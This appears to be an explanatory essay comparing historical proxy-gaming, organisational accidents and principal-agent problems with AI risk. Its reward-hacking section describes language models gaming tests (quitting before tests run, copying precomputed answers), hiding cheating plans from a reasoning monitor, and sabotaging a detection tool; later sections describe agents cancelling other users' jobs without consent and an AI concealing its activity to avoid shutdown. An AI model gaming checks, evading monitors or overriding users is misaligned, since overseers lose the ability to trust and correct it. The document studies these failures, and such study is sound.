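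After about three months, officials noticed live rats with no tails. People had been cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed. Investigators then found rat farms in the suburbs. Vann also told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that a network smuggled rats into Hanoi from across northern Vietnam. The daily figures come from the archive, while Vann reconstructed the explanation from memoirs, medical records and other files. The documents don't show how many of the tails came from farms, so it isn't clear whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats or only wasted money.

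A similar story about colonial Delhi is more famous. British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and released them when the payments stopped. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for this kind of failure but call the event itself "supposed". The story is usually told without a date, an official's name or a supporting document. Since files exist for the Hanoi case, the Delhi story isn't needed as an example.

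### When developers choose the wrong target

A poorly chosen target can make an AI system go wrong even if the system doesn't game it. Hospitals in the United States used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted it to find the sickest people, but they trained it to predict healthcare costs. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that using costs as a proxy for illness was hiding it.

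In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Black patients whose scores qualified them automatically for the programme had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined costs with measures of health, the bias fell by 84%.

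The program predicted costs accurately, as its developers had trained it to do. Strictly speaking, this isn't Goodhart's law either, because cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs from the beginning and didn't become one under pressure. The case resembles the milk test in that cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, just as nitrogen can come from things other than protein.

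Social media feeds put more pressure on the measure. A ranking system predicts which posts a user will click, share or comment on, and puts those at the top. These responses, known as engagement, stand in for what people find worthwhile. From 2017, Facebook's system gave an emoji reaction, including an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". *The Washington Post* reported in 2021, from internal documents, that the company's researchers had found that posts drawing angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero.

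The most serious accusation against engagement ranking concerns Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported the following year that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's ranking systems had promoted anti-Rohingya posts.

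There is strong evidence that Facebook carried incitement, but it is much less certain how much its ranking of posts added to the spread. Myanmar's army secretly ran popular pages to spread propaganda, and Facebook had very few Burmese-speaking moderators, only two in early 2015 according to Reuters. Hatred would therefore have reached many people even if every feed had put the newest posts first. The UN investigators asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

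Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, although nobody has run one in conditions like Myanmar's. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's system chose for several hundred users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the system chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users also said they didn't prefer the political posts the system chose, which is direct evidence that selecting those posts for engagement hadn't made users more satisfied.

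In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) tested whether feed ranking changes people's politics. They moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its normal ranking may have been worse than the one tested.

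A later experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did find an effect. The team used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Guess's team changed many things at once by replacing the whole ranking system, while Piccardi's team changed only how much hostility people saw. Together, the experiments suggest that hostile posts have a small effect on attitudes and that switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove it. They don't support the stronger claim that engagement ranking is the main cause of political division.

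### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers can optimise a language model against a measure and watch the measure fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict how a judge would score an answer and then supply the score in training. The researchers used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they always knew the true score. As they optimised harder against the first reward model, the proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, much as the value of the padded answers did. They didn't expect to see adversarial failures, because models of that time weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but they called it "entirely plausible" that later ones would be.

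In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a model being trained to fix software had learned to cheat on its tests. It made the program quit before the tests ran, or marked the tests as skipped, and the scoring software recorded a success either way. The model often stated its plan in its chain of thought, the working it writes before giving an answer. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read this working, compared with 60% when it could see only the first model's actions.

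The researchers then penalised the model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Avoiding the penalty had become another target, and leaving out the plan was the easiest way to meet it.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on one large set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%). The research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked, which probably explains much of the difference. In one of them, o3 had to make code run faster, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

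Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to make cheating easy to identify. They altered software tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. This isn't an estimate of how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero. On simpler tasks, firmly telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test reduced its cheating from most attempts to about 1%.

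Developers have also reduced the problem through training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported in their system card, a document on testing, that both wrote code designed only to pass particular tests about two-thirds less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these figures describe models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what causes cheating than of how common it is now.

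The most worrying result is that a model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and reason about hiding its aims from its developers. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool that would detect reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

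Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Changing the instructions during training helped most. When the researchers told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. They suggested that models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association.

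The researchers designed this experiment to produce the effect. They gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, so the 12% figure is no guide to how the models Anthropic sells behave. But the tasks were real, and the researchers never trained the model to sabotage anything. The result therefore shows that a narrow fault in an AI system's target can cause much broader misalignment, which we could not have learned from the Soviet quotas or the rat bounty.

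### How close is the match?

The shared mechanism is selection on a proxy. Bonuses led Soviet managers to repeat whatever raised reported output, and bounties led people in Hanoi to repeat whatever produced rat tails. Training likewise reinforces whatever raises a model's score. If a shortcut is easier than the real task and scores just as well, all three processes will tend to produce it. Judged by the conditions in the previous section, this similarity is causally connected to gaming in the historical cases, and experiments show the same connection in AI.

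The evidence on AI is better than the historical evidence in one way. METR counted every attempt, including the 1,079 in which o3 did not cheat on the software tasks. Nobody has made a comparable list of bounties that worked or factories that met their quotas honestly.

The clearest difference is that people who game a target usually know what the people who set it wanted. The suppliers who added melamine to milk knew that buyers were paying for protein. The hospital program had no such knowledge, because it was trained only to predict costs and nothing in it needed to represent the sickness its developers cared about.

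Coding models are somewhere in between. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its solutions had respected the user's intentions, its answer was no. Baker's team found plans to cheat in the written reasoning of the model it studied, and GPT-5 cheated far less when its instructions forbade cheating. These results are good evidence that such models can represent the intended task, but weaker evidence that they do so while cheating, because a model that can recognise a bad solution when asked may not have compared it with the intended task while producing it.

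People also limit their cheating for reasons unrelated to the target. A former Soviet official said that a serious person avoided falsifying reports because it was too dangerous, and many managers presumably had some pride in their work. A model has only the restraints it absorbed from human writing or that developers trained into it, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that rewarding it for cheating can erode them.

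The remedy depends on the kind of failure. The hospital program needed a better target, and no instruction could have helped it. A model that represents the user's intention can respond to an instruction not to cheat, and its written plans can reveal that it is cheating. But Baker's experiment showed that such a model can also learn to hide those plans.

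## Could AI developers drift into disaster as NASA and Boeing did?

The harm a faulty AI model does depends partly on the company that trains it, because its staff choose the tests, set the passing standard and decide when to switch a system off. NASA and Boeing employed skilled engineers and held formal safety reviews, yet NASA approved a launch that killed its crew and Boeing sold an aircraft that crashed twice in five months. Researchers have studied such accidents for decades and still disagree about what causes them.

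### Why organisations have accidents

Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators assumed it had closed. Other instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though nobody died. Each fault was unremarkable by itself, but Perrow argued that no one could have foreseen the combination.

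Perrow thought that such accidents were bound to happen eventually in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because the two features require opposite kinds of management. People running a complex system need freedom to improvise, since no rulebook covers every combination of faults, but tight coupling leaves them no time to improvise, so they also need to follow drilled procedures. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. He therefore recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons instead of trying to manage them better.

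The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA had received years of warnings about the part that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and that engineers and managers had discussed them openly. They followed the rules and believed the launch was safe. She called what happened "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

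Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from her work and later studies. Production pressure makes safety checks look like delays, until the people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger. False assurance from past success leads people to treat each near miss as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy means that information gets lost between departments and levels of management without anyone trying to hide it. Independent oversight erodes when a regulator comes to trust and rely on the company it should be checking. A review of 33 studies found these patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, although researchers who look for drift in an organisation will often find some.

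Perrow and Vaughan disagree about whether better management could prevent these accidents. If Perrow is right, the warning signs make sense only afterwards and even a well-run plant will eventually fail, so the main decision is whether to build it. If Vaughan is right, the signs are there beforehand and a differently organised company might act on them. Perrow didn't count *Challenger* as a normal accident, because engineers had already identified the part that might fail. Three Mile Island fits both theories. Barkett and colleagues point out that its operators had dealt with small faults for years through informal workarounds, without reporting them to anyone who could have seen the pattern.

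Nancy Leveson pointed out that accidents can happen even when every part does its job. In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its landing sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding. The software then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground, as its specification required after a landing. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies her point to AI. Scores for bias, robustness or alignment describe a model by itself, but harm arises from the whole system in which a hospital or company uses it.

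From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous, tightly coupled work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes habits that these organisations tend to share. Staff investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, and everyone looks out for danger, but it is always clear who is accountable for a decision.

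The US Navy's submarine record suggests that these habits can make a large difference. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on the parts that keep water out. It has since lost one submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to sea faster. Better submarine designs presumably also helped reduce losses.

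The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that he sided with Perrow. But no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, as the high-reliability researchers would have expected. Their findings may apply poorly to AI developers, because a carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times on equipment that changes slowly, while a frontier developer replaces its main product every few months.

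### Therac-25, Challenger, the 737 MAX and Knight Capital

The Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died as a result. Earlier models had hardware locks that physically prevented overdoses. When designing the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, left out many of these locks and relied on software, some of it reused from the older machines. One of those machines, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but its locks had always caught the error. The only sign of the fault was an occasional blown fuse, and years of safe use made the software seem safer than it was.

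At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the fault appeared when an operator corrected a mistyped entry within about eight seconds. After the first accident there, in March 1986, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and it gave another patient a fatal dose in April. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the fault by typing quickly. In its safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining where the figure came from. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the case as an example of overconfidence in a design leading operators and regulators to discount reports of harm.

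NASA's shuttle used solid-fuel boosters made by the company Morton Thiokol, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They studied the damage and decided that the rings had enough safety margin, and NASA kept flying. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The next morning, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

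The engineers had weakened their own case that evening by looking mainly at flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so those flights alone did not show the link to cold. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the undamaged flights. It found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

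NASA's 24 earlier flights without a loss were also much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of completing 24 flights safely was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The safe flights therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

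Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old airframe instead of designing a new aircraft, partly so that airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the plane climbed too steeply. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it act on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

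The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Boeing also argued that the successful use of a similar system in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 version worked differently. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

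In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven servers but forgot the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new settings switched it on. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alerts. When trading began, the old function sent out millions of orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those as well. Knight lost $440 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

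Years of drift explain *Challenger* and the 737 MAX fairly well, but less about Knight's disaster, which developed in a morning and depended heavily on speed, as Perrow's theory would predict.

### Do the same mechanisms operate at AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that all four mechanisms are already visible at frontier developers.

| Mechanism | Past case | Suggested counterpart in AI |
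|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch had already slipped several times | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with eroded O-rings | Developers treat each release without a catastrophe as support for their models and their tests |
| Structural secrecy | Information about faults at Three Mile Island never reached the people who could act on it | Safety teams' findings may not reach or sway the people who decide on releases |
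| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety analysis | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

They think the danger is greater than it was at NASA or Boeing, because young companies now face all four at once while working on systems that are harder to understand. They also argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year.

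*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion through six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. One concerns organisations that reject bad news. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, then changed an assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates led to the losses that started a run on the bank. Another lesson concerns companies that shift responsibility to whoever operates the machine. When an Uber self-driving car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. A hospital that makes a nurse approve a chatbot's advice exposes the nurse to the same kind of blame.

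The comparison is plausible, but the examples could describe almost any company in a competitive industry. Evidence from the developers themselves is a better test, and the clearest match is false assurance from past success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking the company's models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. One is its experience with earlier models. The report also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case that experience would be a poor guide.

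Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

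This resembles the case of the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine whose hardware interlocks kept patients safe while people credited its software. If AI models have done little damage because they weren't capable of more, their record is weak evidence that the safeguards work, and it will be weaker evidence for each more capable model.

Oversight is harder to compare. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR still published conclusions that Anthropic might not have welcomed. The review,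 for example, found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The FAA could ground an aircraft but failed to do so in time. METR has shown more independence than the FAA, but it cannot stop a release. It may also be wrong to say that oversight of AI has eroded, since the industry never had a strong regulator.

Production pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes moving it back to developers, who would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a score. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that AI safety cases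 would be hard to make as rigorous. Thiokol's engineers would have been in a much stronger position if NASA's managers had needed to prove that the O-rings would work in the cold. But much depends on who judges the case, because Boeing also produced the documents that the FAA required.

Developers have made more definite progress on speed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes training frontier models without live internet access and stopping them quickly when something goes wrong. Knight had nothing like the central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops output if the system itself breaks down.

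However, the 35 seconds start only once someone decides to act, and Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. Knight lost nearly $10 million a minute on average, so 35 seconds would have cost it about $6 million and half an hour about $290 million. The monitoring also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Baker's experiment at OpenAI showed that a model can learn to leave its plans out of that reasoning.

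### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence fits both drift and ordinary learning. Drift becomes obvious only after a disaster, when investigators can read the files and know which warnings mattered. Before then, a company that revises its safety policy may be learning from what it has found or getting used to danger. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they accept that these cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster.

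Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI differs from the older technologies. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers also know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and several employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk doesn't help much if the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

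They do propose a way to tell learning from drift. Developers who are learning would tighten their safety rules after new information about danger, while those who are drifting would loosen them after a competitor's release. Researchers could test this because the revision histories of several companies' policies are public, but Barkett and colleagues left it for future work.

It is hard to tell from a single episode whether a developer is drifting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and restored limited access. This looks like learning, but NASA's engineers also studied the eroded O-rings and found reasons to keep flying. A stricter standard for the next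 model would be better evidence that the company had learned.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. A company that hid bad news would not have disclosed either. Still, if the company accepts a slightly higher risk in each report and continues work as before, deviance may be becoming normal. Other lapses suggest that staff don't always know what their systems are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of four.

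### Do teams of AI agents repeat group failures?

AI agents increasingly work in teams, dividing up a job and exchanging messages. Researchers can give the same job to hundreds of these teams and count how many do well, which they can't do with a single organization like NASA.

One group failure researchers have looked for is diffusion of responsibility, in which people act less because others could act instead. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

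*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were given a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

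In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which couldn't message one another. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs with a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would do on another task.

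On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they noticed. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught more cases than teams' programs, by about 24 points. After the researchers adjusted for those behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours explained much less on the news task, consistently accounting for part of the gap in only one model.

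The researchers had another Claude model judge the transcripts and told it how each run had ended, which is a weakness in their method. The model had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it may still have been more likely to see neglect in a run it knew had gone badly. Investigators of real disasters have the same problem with hindsight.

Obvious remedies such as group chats, reviews of each other's work and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't consistently close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a designated safety lead, a coding agent with authority to change any file. The specification seemed to make agents more cautious, while the lead made it more likely that somebody tested the whole program. This fits the finding about high-reliability organisations that accountability for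 decisions should be clear, and supports the advice in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an official critic needs access to information and real influence over decisions.

AI agents may ignore faults for a different reason than people do. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that training teaches agents to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that ignores a fault outside its own part may be staying within its task. That is often desirable, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do damage. The pattern resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which failed even though each part met its specification. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals.

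Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the team could message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best possible result. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

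| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

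The results of the computing task looked very like Darley and Latané's. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT and Qwen agents also had the opposite fault. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the total score can improve even when some users have lost their work.

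At the clinic, Opus 5 teams often failed despite having the information they needed. When relevant facts arrived over several calls and a team missed an urgent patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases when their agents couldn't message each other, compared with 69.5% on the same runs when they could. Structural secrecy therefore explains little of their failure, although it may explain more of the failure of Sonnet 5 teams, which often never brought the facts together.

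Appointing a leader helped with the computing budget, as it had with sepsis. When an extra agent directed the others and was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. The clinic needed a different fix. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book an appointment before ending the call. Success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above what the single agent had achieved without those instructions. A company could test such a change on hundreds of simulated mornings before relying on it, but it would have to repeat the work for each new setting, because the instructions that helped at the clinic were specific to booking appointments.

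## What happened when rulers and companies gave power to agents they could not control?

The researchers who tested teams of AI agents could stop them and rewrite their instructions at any time. Rulers who relied on a palace guard, a slave army or a trading company often could do neither. People who fear that AI will escape human control often cite these cases, and economists have a theory of the underlying problem.

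### The principal-agent problem

When one person (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), the two rarely want exactly the same thing, and the agent usually knows more about the work. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal's interests.

Suppose a landowner hires a manager. A good harvest is worth £100,000 and a bad one nothing. Careful work raises the chance of a good harvest from 50% to 80%, but the manager would need £10,000 to make the extra effort worthwhile. If the owner could see him work, she could pay him £10,000 to work carefully and keep £70,000 on average. If she sees only the harvest, she has to offer a bonus for a good one. The bonus must be at least £33,333, because careful work raises his chance of earning it by only 30 percentage points. On average, he collects £26,667 for effort worth £10,000, and she keeps £53,333.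 Economists call his extra £16,667 an agency rent.

Now suppose the manager can sell a good harvest and leave the country with all £100,000. A bonus of £33,333 won't stop him, so the owner has to rely on the police. The worst fears about AI resemble this case, whereas most economic theory is about a manager who might be lazy. The usual remedies depend on conditions that a very capable agent may remove.

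| Remedy | What it requires | If the agent is more capable than the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Serving is worth more to the agent than stealing | Fails once the agent can take more than the principal can offer |
| Monitoring | Someone can judge the agent's work | Fails if nobody can follow the work |
| Rivalry between agents | The agents don't combine against the principal | May survive, because a rival can be as capable as the agent |
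| Dismissal | Someone can enforce it, and the principal can manage without the agent | Fails if the agent is too strong or too useful |

A contract that specified what the agent should do in every situation would solve the problem, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that people can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything that matters. The reward signal used to train an AI system has the same gaps, which the paper calls "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

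Their example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows law and custom would hold her responsible for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Language models have absorbed many such customs from human writing, so the contrast between worker and machine is weaker than it was in 2018. But the coding models that cheated on their tests show that a system can represent what people want and still do something else.

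Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to carry out the decision. An emperor may have the right to dismiss his guards but be unable to do it. As Wiener's point about off switches implies, real authority requires information as well as force, so a system with the goal of staying on would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

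In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would gradually gain influence until people lost control. Hanson argued that the large literature on agency failures counts against this scenario, and that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to show why.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson searched the principal-agent literature and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Losses in these models are usually modest, but the models leave out the situations people fear from AI, so they give us little reason to expect modest losses there, and no reason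 to expect a catastrophe either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more optimistic about the theory, arguing that it already has terms for ways AI agents might secretly pursue their own goals. Those terms may help researchers describe the problem, but the theory's remedies still need someone who can enforce them.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued in his reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, that agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. If he is right, an army that can overthrow its government usually will. Carlier and Davidson suggested that cases of rulers killed by their own guards may resemble AI risk more closely than the usual economic models do.

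### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, set up the Praetorian Guard in about 27 BC to protect himself. He paid its men roughly three times as much as ordinary soldiers. He kept only three of its nine cohorts in Rome and later split the command between two prefects so that neither could act alone.

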